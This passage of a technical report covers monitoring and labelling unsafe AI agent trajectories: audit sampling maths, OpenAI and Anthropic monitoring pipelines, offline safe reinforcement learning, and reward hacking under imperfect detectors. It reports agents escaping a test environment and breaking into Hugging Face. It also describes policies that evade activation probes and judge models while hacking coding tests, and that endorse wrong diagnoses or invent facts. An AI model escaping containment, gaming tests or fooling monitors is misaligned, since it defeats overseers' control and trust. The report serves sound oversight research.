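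Using two different detectors at the first stage can reduce this problem. If each has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and their errors are independent, escalating anything that either one flags gives 99% recall. This would escalate about 106,000 trajectories, so the team would probably want a second stage before people read them. A language-model judge is better paired with a probe or a written rule than with a second language model, because a probe or rule uses different evidence and may catch some of what the judge misses.

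Reviewers can also label trajectories before they see the detector's output. For part of the sample, they can read the agent's actions and the results without its explanations. If they find more unsafe trajectories this way, the explanations have probably been misleading them.

### Auditing the trajectories labelled safe

The first detector in the example labels 941,500 trajectories safe, of which 1,000 are unsafe. The team doesn't know how many are unsafe, so it has people read a random sample of 1,000 trajectories labelled safe, which costs $10,000. Such an audit would find about one unsafe trajectory on average, and about a third of such audits would find none.

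Finding none leaves a lot of room for missed cases. If a share p of the unflagged trajectories is unsafe, the chance that n random ones are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on p at 95% confidence, which is approximately

p = 3 / n.

With n = 1,000, the limit is 0.3%, or about 2,800 missed trajectories. The detector's true recall could then be as low as 76%, since it would have flagged 9,000 of about 11,800 unsafe trajectories.

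The next table shows how many trajectories people would have to read, without finding an unsafe one, to be 95% confident that the detector had missed fewer than a given number of unsafe trajectories.

| Missed trajectories to rule out | People must read | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2,800 | 1,000 | $10,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,800 | $28,000 |
| 100 | 28,000 | $280,000 |
| 10 | 244,000 | $2.4 million |
| 1 | 894,000 | $8.9 million |

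To be 95% confident that the detector missed nothing, people would have to read 95% of the unflagged trajectories, which is nearly as much work as a full review. An audit small enough to be practical therefore cannot rule out a single missed case, even where one could do severe damage.

An audit that finds unsafe trajectories gives a rough estimate of how many were missed, as well as a limit on that number. Finding three in 1,000 would suggest about 2,800 missed cases, with a 95% confidence interval from about 600 to 8,200.

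Reviewers' errors can also distort an audit. At a 2% false positive rate, they would wrongly label about 20 of the 1,000 trajectories unsafe, when only one really is. Without a check, the team would estimate that the detector had missed almost 20,000 cases. Two more people should therefore read every trajectory that reviewers label unsafe, which would cost only about $400 here. Reviewers also overlook some unsafe trajectories. If their recall is 90% and they find none in the audit, the upper limit on cases the detector missed rises from 2,800 to about 3,100.

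Language models can read far larger samples than people can. To study rare misbehaviour, OpenAI took about 100,000 conversations from a public collection, had five of its models each write a new final reply, and used a language model to grade the replies. OpenAI then compared the results with rates estimated from at least about 200,000 real conversations per model.

In its trials, Snowflake had three reasoning models independently review every trajectory, including those its system had classified as harmless, and sent disagreements to people. Doing this for the 941,500 unflagged trajectories would cost about $424,000 at 15 cents per model reading. People could read 42,000 randomly chosen trajectories for the same money. The three models would probably find more of the missed cases. But if all three overlook the same kind of misbehaviour, they will all label it safe and no person will review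 it, so a smaller random audit by people is still useful.

### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Many of the unsafe trajectories that a useful detector misses score just below its threshold. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 missed trajectories are among the 41,500 highest-scoring unflagged ones, and the other 200 are among the remaining 900,000. If people read 300 from the high-scoring group and 700 from the rest, they will find about six unsafe trajectories on average, compared with about one if they read 1,000 unflagged trajectories at random for the same $10,000.

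Because people read a larger share of the high-scoring group, the team has to estimate each group separately:

estimated misses = N₁ × u₁ / n₁ + N₂ × u₂ / n₂.

Here N is the number of trajectories in a group, n is the number that people read, and u is the number of those that were unsafe. If people found six unsafe trajectories among the 300 and none among the 700, the estimate would be 41,500 × 6 / 300 = 830. Treating all 1,000 readings as one random sample would give about 5,600.

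In this example, dividing the sample reduces the standard error of the estimate from about 970 to about 600. A simple random sample would need about 2,600 readings to reach the same standard error.

The divided sample is worse at ruling out missed cases far below the threshold. If reviewers find none among 700 trajectories, the rate in the large group could still be 0.43%, or about 3,900 missed trajectories. A detector could easily give a very low score to a kind of misbehaviour absent from its training data. It is therefore better to keep the random audit of 1,000 and spend another $3,000 on reviewing 300 trajectories near the threshold.

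The trajectories that the second detector clears need a separate sample. With the original first threshold, it clears 40,050, of which 450 are unsafe. That is 1.1%, about ten times the rate among the trajectories that the first detector passed, so reviewers would probably find three or four unsafe trajectories in a sample of 300.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide the work

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes four automated layers followed by a human response. NDTV Profit summarises what each one does:

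- **Activation probes** flag possible problems. OpenAI designed them to catch as much as possible, even at the cost of false alarms.
- **A model-based reviewer** examines the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
- **An investigative agent** reconstructs what happened. It can read more of the agent's history and run code in an isolated environment.
- **An automated investigation**, for sensitive work such as training runs, compares the transcript with network logs and other outside records before deciding whether to alert a person.

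The reviewer also receives a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI* (2026) says the company is still testing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

In the assumed dataset, a 5% sample would contain about 47,000 unflagged trajectories, including about 50 of the 1,000 unsafe ones that were missed. The stronger judge could read the whole sample for about $7,100, compared with $470,000 for people. If the judge never made mistakes and found nothing, the team could be 95% confident that fewer than about 60 unsafe trajectories remained unflagged. But the sample can only test for misbehaviour that the judge can recognise.

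OpenAI skips the probes for its largest reinforcement learning runs and for employees' use of its coding agent Codex, and sends both straight to the model-based reviewer. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes. Having the stronger judge read everything in the assumed dataset would cost $150,000, ten times as much as the cheap detector, but would remove one stage at which an unsafe trajectory could be missed.

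OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the activity it covers, though this varies widely between workloads. At that rate, a team that spent $1 million generating trajectories would spend about $200,000 monitoring them.

According to Diario TI, OpenAI has too many false alarms to alert staff around the clock about everything. Only alerts about its most advanced training runs can go out at night. Alerts about most other activity go out during working hours, and alerts about internal use of Codex are switched off.

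Help Net Security, citing the Oxford and SaferAI analysis, reports that people at Anthropic read about thirty summaries a week from the system that monitors the company's internal coding agents. At that rate, reading one summary for each of the 58,500 flags in the assumed dataset would take more than 37 years.

Anthropic also checks part of its internal traffic only by sampling, at a rate of 0.2%, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). Several incidents from its cybersecurity evaluations fell in that part. At that rate, a kind of misbehaviour has to occur about 1,500 times to have a 95% chance of appearing in the sample. At OpenAI's 5% rate, it has to occur 59 times. The model or person reviewing the sampled trajectory still has to detect it.

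Snowflake's system now handles about 18,000 trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or fewer than 36. One person could read those in six hours at ten minutes each. But the low flag rate may also mean that the system misses many unsafe trajectories. If 1% of the trajectories were unsafe, a detector that flagged only 0.2% could not have a recall above 20%. The base rate at Snowflake may be far lower, but only an audit of the unflagged trajectories could establish that.

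### Monitoring for incidents and labelling for training

Most of these systems are meant to stop an incident while it is happening. This is easier than labelling in one respect, because an incident often involves many trajectories and a monitor needs to catch only one of them. A monitor with 40% recall on each trajectory has a 99% chance of catching at least one of ten, if its errors are independent. Used for labelling, the same monitor would on average leave six of the ten in the training data as safe.

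In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and later broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When OpenAI afterwards replayed the recorded behaviour through its improved monitors, they raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. Diario TI notes that nobody outside the company has published a check of this result. The replay suggests that the monitors could have stopped the incident, but it doesn't measure how many of the unsafe trajectories they would have labelled correctly.

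Speed also matters more for incidents. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, staff who receive a top-priority alert must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. People labelling a fixed dataset can take a week over a difficult case, ask for more evidence or bring in another reviewer.

A flag from an incident monitor may never become a training label. NDTV Profit reports that when one of OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour flags a training sample, OpenAI keeps the sample in training and leaves its reward unchanged. OpenAI is concerned that penalising such samples would teach models to hide their misbehaviour. Anthropic has a separate monitor that searches its training data for reward hacking, and Diario TI reports that Anthropic does not train its models against that monitor either.

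OpenAI treats cleaning training data as a separate task in its September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express's summary, the guidelines say developers should clean training datasets with AI agents as well as manual review and quality checks, and adjust graders to penalise models that exploit the test environment. They also call for live monitoring with high recall and alerts that can pause a run automatically. The summary gives no figures for how to divide the cleaning between agents and people.

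Monitors can also track how behaviour changes during training, even if many individual flags are wrong. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes counting flags across training steps and using the trend to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. The detector in the assumed example would flag about 585 trajectories in a batch of 10,000 at a 1% base rate, and about 670 at 2%. Random variation between batches would be about 24 flags, so the team would probably notice the increase before anyone read a trajectory. People would then need to check some of the flags, because a change in the tasks could raise the false positive rate and produce the same increase.

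## Training on a fixed dataset with few or imperfect human labels

The simplest way to train on a labelled dataset is to drop the trajectories labelled unsafe and use behaviour cloning on the rest. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to take the action that the dataset records for each situation. It ignores reward and cost, so the policy's safety depends largely on which trajectories the team keeps, and the policy is also trained to imitate any unsafe trajectory that the labels miss.

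### What each error does to the policy

Removing unsafe trajectories can reduce reward even when every label is correct. Liu and colleagues used behaviour cloning to train policies on either all trajectories or only the safe ones, with exact labels from the simulator. On 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, policies trained on all trajectories averaged about three times the permitted level of safety violations, while those trained on safe trajectories averaged 75% of the permitted level. Average reward fell from 0.46 to 0.34, on a scale where 0 and 1 are roughly the lowest and highest rewards recorded for the task. In a driving simulator, it fell from 0.42 to 0.18.

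The same researchers used their corruption tool to make up to 10% of the high-cost trajectories look safe and highly rewarded, and several algorithms did much worse as a result. CPQ, which treats unsafe actions as though they were absent from the data, earned substantially less reward and incurred higher costs on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks. This test is harsher than ordinary labelling errors, which hide the danger without inflating the reward.

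Losing safe trajectories can make a policy less safe as well as less capable. Most of the algorithms in the benchmark had higher costs when they trained on less data. It also matters which trajectories are missing. In another test, Liu and colleagues removed the low-cost trajectories with the highest rewards and kept the high-cost ones. On one group of robot tasks, the resulting policies usually had high rewards and high costs, probably because most of the remaining examples of success were dangerous. A detector that labels fast, skilful driving as reckless could have a similar effect if it also misses some reckless driving.

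Some offline methods can tolerate very bad reward labels. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues trained policies on rewards that were zero everywhere or had the wrong sign. On many standard datasets, the policies still performed well and behaved safely. The researchers argue that this happens because the algorithms avoid actions that the data doesn't cover, and because the way people collect such data already favours good behaviour. This would give less protection in a dataset full of unsafe trajectories, because the data would cover unsafe actions too.

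### Learning from the unsafe trajectories

Screening makes no use of the unsafe trajectories, although they show what the policy should avoid. Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, developed a method called TraC that trains on both kinds:

1. Put every trajectory that exceeds the cost budget in an "undesirable" set.
2. Rank the safe trajectories by reward. Put those at the top in a "desirable" set, and those at the bottom in the undesirable set.
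3. Clone the whole dataset to get a reference policy.
4. Train a policy that is more likely than the reference to produce the desirable trajectories and less likely to produce the undesirable ones.

For the last step, TraC gives each trajectory a score:

score = α Σ γᵗ log [ π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t) ].

Here π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the new policy takes the recorded action a_t in situation s_t, and π_ref is the same probability for the reference policy. The constant α scales the score, and γ gives later steps less weight. TraC converts the score into a probability that the trajectory is desirable, 1 / (1 + exp(−score)). For example, for a one-step trajectory with α = 1, if the new policy is twice as likely as the reference to take the recorded action, the score is log 2 and the probability is two-thirds. Training raises this probability for desirable trajectories and lowers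 it for undesirable ones.

Desirable trajectories receive weights between 0.5 and 1, with higher weights for higher rewards. Every unsafe trajectory receives a weight of 1, regardless of its reward.

Gong and colleagues tested TraC on the 38 datasets that Liu and colleagues published. In the table, the first number is the average reward and the second is the average cost, where a cost of 1 equals the budget.

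| Tasks | Cloning everything | Cloning safe trajectories | TraC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (21) | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.40 / 0.92 |
| BulletSafetyGym, shorter robot tasks (8) | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.61 / 0.52 |
| Driving (9) | 0.42 / 2.06 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 0.53 / 0.55 |

TraC recovered much of the reward lost to screening, and on the driving tasks it earned more than cloning all the trajectories. Most of the benefit came from the desirable trajectories. In a test on three tasks, policies trained only on undesirable trajectories earned very little reward and sometimes had very high costs, because they had no examples of what to do instead.

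TraC requires a label for every trajectory. Gong and colleagues took the labels from the simulator's cost totals, so their results don't show how labelling errors would affect the method. TraC could be more sensitive to these errors than screening is. An unsafe trajectory with a high reward that was wrongly labelled safe would join the desirable set with a weight close to 1. A safe trajectory wrongly labelled unsafe would join the undesirable set at full weight, and training would push the policy away from its actions.

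### Scoring trajectories from clip comparisons

If the team can't afford to label every trajectory, it can train a filter on cheaper judgements and check the result with a small number of labels. For each dataset, *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) used 200 safety labels and 1,000 comparisons between short clips. At the $10 per review assumed earlier, 200 labels would cost $2,000, compared with $20,000 to label all 2,000 trajectories in a dataset of that size. If each comparison took a minute at $60 an hour, the comparisons would add $1,000.

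The clips are 30 steps long. A neural network learns a value for every situation from the comparisons. The method is the same as for the step costs described earlier, except that safer situations get higher values. A trajectory's score is the average value of its situations.

The comparisons covered only 1.4% to 4.2% of the situations in each dataset, so the network had to extrapolate to the rest. Its values for individual situations were noisy, but averaging them over hundreds of steps cancelled much of the noise. On the fifteen tasks, the rank correlation between score and true cost ranged from −0.55 to −0.93, where −1 would mean the score put the trajectories in the right order.

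The simulator generated the comparisons in these experiments. Haroon and Fleming also took the clips from trajectories in the quarters of the dataset with the lowest and highest costs, which probably made the safer clip easier to identify than in a random pair. A team without a cost function would have to choose pairs some other way, such as with a rough detector.

### Why the filter keeps or drops whole trajectories

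Haroon and Fleming got better results from dropping whole unsafe trajectories than from keeping their safe clips, even though dropping a trajectory can discard many safe steps. Policies cloned from only the truly safe trajectories stayed within budget on 12 of 15 tasks, compared with 2 for policies cloned from only the truly safe clips. Haroon and Fleming argue that avoiding a hazard takes a sequence of actions, and that cutting trajectories into clips breaks up these sequences.

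They also give a simple theoretical example. Suppose a robot moves down a corridor and chooses a safe or an unsafe action at each of ten steps. An expert who always acts safely produced 20% of the trajectories. A careless driver, who acts safely with 70% probability at each step, produced the rest. About 22% of all the trajectories are safe throughout.

The safe action makes up 76% of the data at each step (20% + 80% × 70%). A policy that clones all the data therefore chooses it 76% of the time and completes all ten steps safely in only about 6% of attempts (0.76¹⁰). It loses the expert's consistency because it mixes the expert's actions with the careless driver's at each step. If the team clones only the trajectories with no unsafe action, the policy always acts safely.

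Giving safer steps more weight can help in the corridor, but the weight needed grows with the number of steps. When Haroon and Fleming weighted steps by their exact costs on real tasks, the policies exceeded the budget on seven of nine. Accurate step labels may therefore be of little use for reweighting single steps, though other methods can learn from them.

### Auditing the selection

The score ranks trajectories but does not give a cutoff for which ones to keep. When Haroon and Fleming set the cutoff from the comparisons alone, the policies stayed within budget on only 4 of 15 tasks. Their main method sets the cutoff using 200 trajectories drawn at random from the whole dataset, each labelled only by whether it exceeded the budget.

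The team first chooses the largest unsafe share it will accept in the selection (here 25%) and an error level (here 10%). It then tests the 15% of trajectories with the highest scores. In a dataset of 2,000, this is 300 trajectories, of which about 30 will be among the 200 with labels.

A selection of 300 breaks the 25% limit if it contains at least 76 unsafe trajectories. The test calculates how likely the 30 labels would be to include so few unsafe ones if there were exactly 76. Drawing without replacement follows the hypergeometric distribution, so the probability of finding k or fewer is

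p = Σ C(76, i) × C(224, 30 − i) / C(300, 30), for i from 0 to k,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The selection passes if p is no more than 10%.

| Unsafe trajectories among the 30 labels | p | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | Pass |
| 4 | 8.0% | Pass |
| 5 | 17.7% | Fail |
| 6 | 32.2% | Fail |

The selection therefore passes only if at most four of the 30 labelled trajectories (13%) are unsafe, although the limit is 25%. With so few labels, a selection needs an unsafe share well below the limit to have a good chance of passing. One that was 10% unsafe would pass 83% of the time, while one that was 20% unsafe would pass only 24% of the time, even though both meet the limit.

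If the top 15% passes, the procedure tests the top 20%, then the top 25%, and so on up to 70%. It stops at the first failure and returns the last selection that passed. Running several tests does not raise the overall error rate above 10%. The procedure can return a selection that breaks the limit only if it passes the smallest such selection in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

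The calculation is valid for any score, however poor, as long as the team finalizes the scores and the list of thresholds before drawing the 200 trajectories. The team could therefore use a language-model judge's score instead of the one from clip comparisons. A bad score would make the selections less pure, so they would fail more often.

### What the certificate covers

The procedure is guaranteed to have at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection that breaks the limit. Haroon and Fleming checked this by drawing the audit sample 2,000 times for each combination of dataset, scoring network and sample size. The highest rate of false certificates was 7.8%.

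This does not mean that at least 90% of certificates are correct. For the simulated Ant robot, even the best selections exceeded the limit. The procedure issued certificates in under 1% of draws, but all of them were wrong. In PointGoal1, a task of steering a simple robot to a goal, it issued certificates in 65% of draws, and 7% of those certificates were wrong.

By Bayes' rule, the chance that a certificate is wrong is at most the error level divided by the chance of certification. For PointGoal1, this limit is 10% / 65%, or about 15%. A team can estimate the chance of certification from the labels it already has. In tests with new draws, limits estimated this way held wherever certification happened at least 10% of the time, but often failed where it was rarer.

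If the top 15% fails, the procedure certifies no selection. The team still gets a training set, marked as uncertified. Its size comes from a cautious estimate of how much of the dataset is safe. For example, if 60 of the 200 labels are "safe", the estimate is about 26%, and the team keeps roughly the top 26% by score.

More labels can help only if the filter can produce a clean enough selection. On PointGoal1, where the cleanest selection was 12.7 percentage points below the limit, 140 labels gave a 50% chance of certification and about 360 gave a 90% chance. On a harder task with a car, the margin was 3.7 points, and a 50% chance required more than 1,000 labels. On six of the fourteen datasets in this analysis, no selection met the limit, so the team would need a better filter or different data.

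### Results on fifteen tasks

Haroon and Fleming cloned the selections from fifteen of Liu and colleagues' datasets and measured how often the policies stayed within budget on average.

| Training method | Safety labels | Tasks within budget |
|---|---|---|
| Clone everything | None | 2 of 15 |
| Clone a random selection | None | 1 of 15 |
| Clone the truly safe trajectories | One for every trajectory | 12 of 15 |
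| Filter with clip comparisons, then audit | 200, plus 1,000 comparisons | 12 of 15 |
| Filter with a classifier trained on the labels | 200 | 11 of 15 |
| The same, trained on exact cost totals | 200 numbers | 12 of 15 |
| CDT, which uses reward and cost targets | A cost for every step | 5 of 15 |

The audited filter and cloning the truly safe trajectories each stayed within budget on 12 of the 15 tasks, and both failed on the same three. The filter's selections were certified on only 4 tasks. On the other 11, the policies were trained on uncertified selections, and 8 of those policies stayed within budget.

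The certificate is stricter than the constraint on the policy. It counts a trajectory with a cost of 26 as unsafe when the budget is 25, while the policy only has to stay within budget on average. A selection can therefore fail the audit and still produce a policy that meets the budget.

A classifier trained on exact cost totals was not clearly better than one trained on yes-or-no labels. It kept one more task within budget, but this difference was within the variation between label samples, and its selections were less pure on 11 of the 15 tasks.

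The case for clip comparisons is also weak on these tasks. The classifier trained on 200 labels did almost as well, although using every label for training leaves none for an audit. When Haroon and Fleming used 100 labels for training and 100 for auditing, the policies were as safe as with the comparisons, and certificates were about as common (9% of runs, compared with 11%). With 200 labels for each, the classifier's certification rate rose to 24%. A team that can label whole trajectories may do better to buy more labels instead of comparisons.

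Classifiers may need so few labels here because safety depends on simple features, such as speed or distance from a hazard. When the researchers cut the training data from about 200,000 labelled situations to 2,000, the classifier still kept 10 tasks within budget. Coding agents' transcripts vary much more, so 200 labels might not be enough to train a useful filter for them.

Both ways of filtering lowered reward substantially. On PointGoal1, cloning all trajectories gave a reward of 17.5 and a cost of 36.9, above the budget of 25. Cloning only the truly safe trajectories gave a reward of 10.4 and a cost of 12.6, while the audited filter gave a reward of 7.2 and a cost of 8.7. In a separate test with a simulated drone, reward fell from 383 to 160 with exact labels and to 42 with the audited filter. The drone met its cost budget but did little of the task.

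### How much contamination a learner can tolerate

How many unsafe trajectories a selection can contain before it is unsuitable for training depends on the learner. The constrained decision transformer (CDT) predicts actions that would achieve a given target reward and target cost. It tends to imitate the trajectories with the highest rewards, whereas behaviour cloning averages over the whole selection.

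Suppose that 90% of the selected trajectories have a cost of 5 and a reward of 10, and the other 10% have a cost of 60 and a reward of 20. The average cost is 10.5, so a cloned policy that reproduced the average would be well within a budget of 25. But a learner trained to reach a reward of 20 would have only the trajectories with a cost of 60 as examples, and these exceed the budget.

Haroon and Fleming trained both learners on certified selections. On PointGoal1, they had these average costs:

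| Training data | Cloning | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| All trajectories | 36.9 | 36.8 |
| Selection certified at the 40% limit | 12.3 | 41.5 |
| Selection certified at the 25% limit | 8.8 | 5.4 |

At the 40% limit, filtering did not make CDT safer on this task. The selections that passed were 28% to 32% unsafe, and CDT exceeded the budget on all three tested. At the 25% limit, the selections were 12% to 24% unsafe, and CDT stayed within budget on all of them, but its reward fell from 20.2 on the full data to 5.2 on the selection in the table.

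The pattern was similar elsewhere. Eight tasks received certificates at the 40% limit, and the researchers tried three selections for each. Cloning stayed within budget on 22 of the 24 selections, and CDT on 14. CDT exceeded the budget on at least one selection in each of the four navigation tasks. At the 25% limit, CDT stayed within budget in all 36 training runs, across three selections for each of four tasks.

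A team should therefore choose the learner before deciding how many missed trajectories it can accept. Filtering the selected trajectories again for high reward carries the same risk as CDT. In a task where a one-legged robot hops, keeping only the higher-reward half of an uncertified selection raised the average cost to 82, against a budget of 20. Haroon and Fleming allow this step only when the selection is certified.

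### Unsafe policies from clean data

A policy cloned from mostly safe trajectories can still be unsafe. On Swimmer, where a snake-like robot must stay below a speed limit, only 14.5% of the trajectories that the audited filter selected were unsafe, but the policy cloned from that selection had an average cost of 59, against a budget of 20.

Keeping too little data may have caused this failure. The selection was uncertified, so its size came from the cautious estimate of the safe share. A larger selection from the same filter produced an average cost of 15, but results varied widely between training runs, so the comparison is uncertain. On the hopping task, by contrast, keeping less data lowered the average cost from 33 to 3.

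Perfect labels didn't prevent unsafe policies either. When Haroon and Fleming cloned only the truly safe trajectories, the policies still exceeded the budget on three tasks, including Swimmer, where the average cost was 37. Some training trajectories were only just within budget, so small imitation errors could push a policy over it. A yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a trajectory with a cost of 24 from one with a cost of 0. The score from clip comparisons favours trajectories further below the limit, which may be why the filtered policies usually had lower costs than those trained with perfect labels.

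Trajectories can also have low costs but be poor examples to imitate. For a running robot called HalfCheetah, the researchers selected the trajectories with the lowest rewards. These had an average cost of 40, compared with 115 for the full dataset, but the policy cloned from them had a cost of 109. The recorded behaviour was incoherent, and the policy reproduced neither its rewards nor its costs.

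Staying within budget on average still allows many unsafe attempts. Across the fifteen tasks, Haroon and Fleming estimate with 90% confidence that the share of attempts over budget is at most 22.4% for the audited filter, 24.3% for perfect labels and 62.7% for cloning everything.

A team therefore has to test the trained policy as well as the data, in a simulator or an isolated environment if possible. It should test each training run separately. On one task, in which a robot circles within boundaries, three of five runs had average costs between 5 and 7, but the other two had average costs of 28 and 59. The size and purity of the training selection poorly predicted which runs would go wrong.

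### Errors in the labels

Haroon and Fleming tested how errors in the clip comparisons affect the filter. When they reversed 30% of the comparisons at random, the safe share of the selection fell by 5 to 14 percentage points on the navigation tasks and by 38 points on Swimmer. In another test, 5% to 15% of the comparisons were wrong, and errors were more likely when the two clips had similar costs, as they might be with human reviewers. These errors made almost no difference on the navigation tasks but lowered the safe share by 33 points on Swimmer.

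A few errors occasionally helped. With a walking robot, reversing 5% of the comparisons raised the safe share from 83.4% to 85.5%. The rate of false certificates never exceeded 10% in these tests, and reached it once.

The 200 audit labels came from the simulator and stayed correct throughout. The comparisons also came from the simulator, and the researchers then added errors to them. The experiments therefore don't show how well the audit works with human reviewers. If reviewers give the audit labels, the certificate puts an upper limit on the share of the selection that they would call unsafe, which may differ from the share that is unsafe.

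If reviewers recognised 90% of unsafe trajectories and never flagged safe ones, a selection could meet the 25% limit according to their labels and still be nearly 28% unsafe. If they recognised only 60%, it could be about 42% unsafe, which is more contamination than CDT could handle on PointGoal1. A larger audit sample would not correct this, because reviewers would keep missing the same kinds of trajectory.

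False positives in the audit cause acceptable selections to be rejected. In the worked example, a selection that was 10% unsafe had an 83% chance of passing. If reviewers also flagged 10% of the safe trajectories, 19% of the selection would look unsafe and its chance of passing would fall to 29%. Having three people read each of the 200 trajectories would cost about $6,000 and remove many of the false positives and false negatives that reviewers make independently.

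The 25% limit suits these robot datasets because most of their trajectories are unsafe. It would be useless for the assumed dataset of a million trajectories, where only 1% are unsafe before any filtering. Removing the trajectories flagged by a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would leave about 0.1% of the rest unsafe. To certify a limit of 0.2% at the same error level, people would have to label about 1,150 of the remaining trajectories, for $11,500, and find none unsafe. Even with perfect reviewers, the remaining set would pass this test only about 29% of the time, so a team that wanted to pass reliably would have to label several times as many trajectories.

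## Training a policy while a detector supplies the labels

Labelling errors don't change the trajectories in a stored dataset. In online training, however, if the detector misses one kind of unsafe behaviour that earns a high reward, each update makes that behaviour more common in the next trajectories. A detector that misses 5% of unsafe trajectories at the start could miss most of them a few hundred updates later, even though the detector itself hasn't changed.

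This can happen without any intention to deceive. Many of the experiments below use GRPO, in which the policy attempts each task several times and the attempts with above-average reward for the group become more likely. If three of 16 attempts cheat and the detector penalises two of them, the third still has one of the highest rewards in the group. The update then favours whatever made the third attempt different from the other two.

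### Random and systematic errors

A detector's errors are random if every unsafe trajectory has the same chance of being missed and every safe one has the same chance of being wrongly flagged. They are systematic if they depend on some feature of the trajectory, such as its format. A policy can learn to trigger systematic errors by producing that feature, but it cannot learn to trigger random ones.

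Most of the evidence on this difference comes from training with noisy verifiers, programs or models that set the reward by checking whether an answer is correct. Accepting a wrong answer corresponds to missing an unsafe trajectory, and rejecting a correct answer corresponds to flagging a safe one.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed random errors mathematically. Their result depends on Youden's index,

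J = recall − false positive rate,

which has the same value whichever class counts as positive. In a simplified model of GRPO, the share p of bad answers changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J / σ) p² (1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every term except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. With a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 20%, J is 0.4, and bad answers become rarer, though more slowly than with perfect labels. If J is negative, they take over. When Rad and colleagues added random errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python, its accuracy rose or fell as the sign of J predicted.

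In this model, random errors delay learning without changing its final result. Real training runs have less time and more constraints than the model assumes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that random errors could also lower final accuracy, by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points in one set of experiments.

Systematic errors can do much more damage. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models on arithmetic problems with known answers, which let them add errors of any kind to the verifier. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a particular format, the policy stopped using that format and then learned normally. The outcome was worse when the verifier accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% with one word and fell to 0.6% with another,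 compared with 85.6% under a perfect verifier. The second word tended to appear with a different solution method that usually gave wrong answers, so rewarding the word also rewarded that method.

The verifier's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. Training could collapse even when very few of the policy's early answers triggered the error. In another comparison, the verifier with the higher error rate did less damage because its errors followed a different pattern.

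Systematic errors are less harmful if the policy cannot exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines errors already present in a set of programming tests, rather than artificial ones. Gupta and Joshi report that such leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. They conclude that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. The evidence is narrow, however. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and none trained agents on long tasks.

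### Real detectors in a coding environment

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested detectors in three environments where Qwen3-4B, a small open model, began to reward hack without prompting or preparation.

| Task | Reward | Hack |
|---|---|---|
| Solve programming problems | 3.0 for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Replace the function that runs the tests |
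| Answer medical questions | 1.0 for agreeing with a physician, 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient | Endorse the patient's wrong diagnosis |
| Write short biographies | Number of facts (counted double), share of facts that are true, and writing quality | Add invented facts |

A coding run had 400 updates, each based on 16 attempts at each of 16 problems, for a total of 102,400 trajectories. Labelling them all would cost about $1 million at the $10 per review assumed earlier. The researchers repeated every experiment ten times with different random seeds, which changed the order of the training problems.

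Training in the coding environment used two kinds of detector: an activation probe trained on other datasets about deception, and a language-model judge, Qwen3 235B, whose instructions described reward hacking in general but did not mention this loophole. When either detector flagged a trajectory, the reward fell by 3.0.

All ten runs without a detector learned to hack, and most runs with a penalty from either the probe or the judge still did. The policies trained with the judge were only slightly better at solving problems than the original model, and those trained with the probe were slightly worse.

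The policies had learned to evade the detectors. The policy trained against the probe did so in two stages. It first produced more of the hacks that the probe already scored as harmless. After hacking had become common, the model's internal activity changed so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. Wong and colleagues call this change representation drift, and they measured it by running the text through both the original and the trained model. The policy trained against the judge produced more hacks with features that the judge tended to misread.

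To separate evasion from ordinary inaccuracy, the researchers simulated detectors by reversing some of the true labels at random, so the errors had no pattern to exploit. At 70% and 90% accuracy, the simulated detectors matched or beat real detectors of similar or higher accuracy, both at suppressing hacking and at preserving the policy's ability to solve problems. Before training, the real probe was 76% accurate and the real judge 86%.

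Accuracy before training was also a poor guide to which judge would work best:

| Judge | Accuracy before training | Recall | False positive rate | Problems solved by the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 85.7% | 67.3% | 3.5% | 12.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | 85.2% | 67.0% | 4.2% | 19.4% |

These two judges scored almost the same on a fixed test set, but GLM 5.1, the more capable model, lost less accuracy as the policy trained. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy among the four that Wong and colleagues tested, though four is a small sample. Reasoning before giving a verdict made Qwen3 235B more accurate at the end of training but made GLM 5.1 less accurate.

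### When hacking pays

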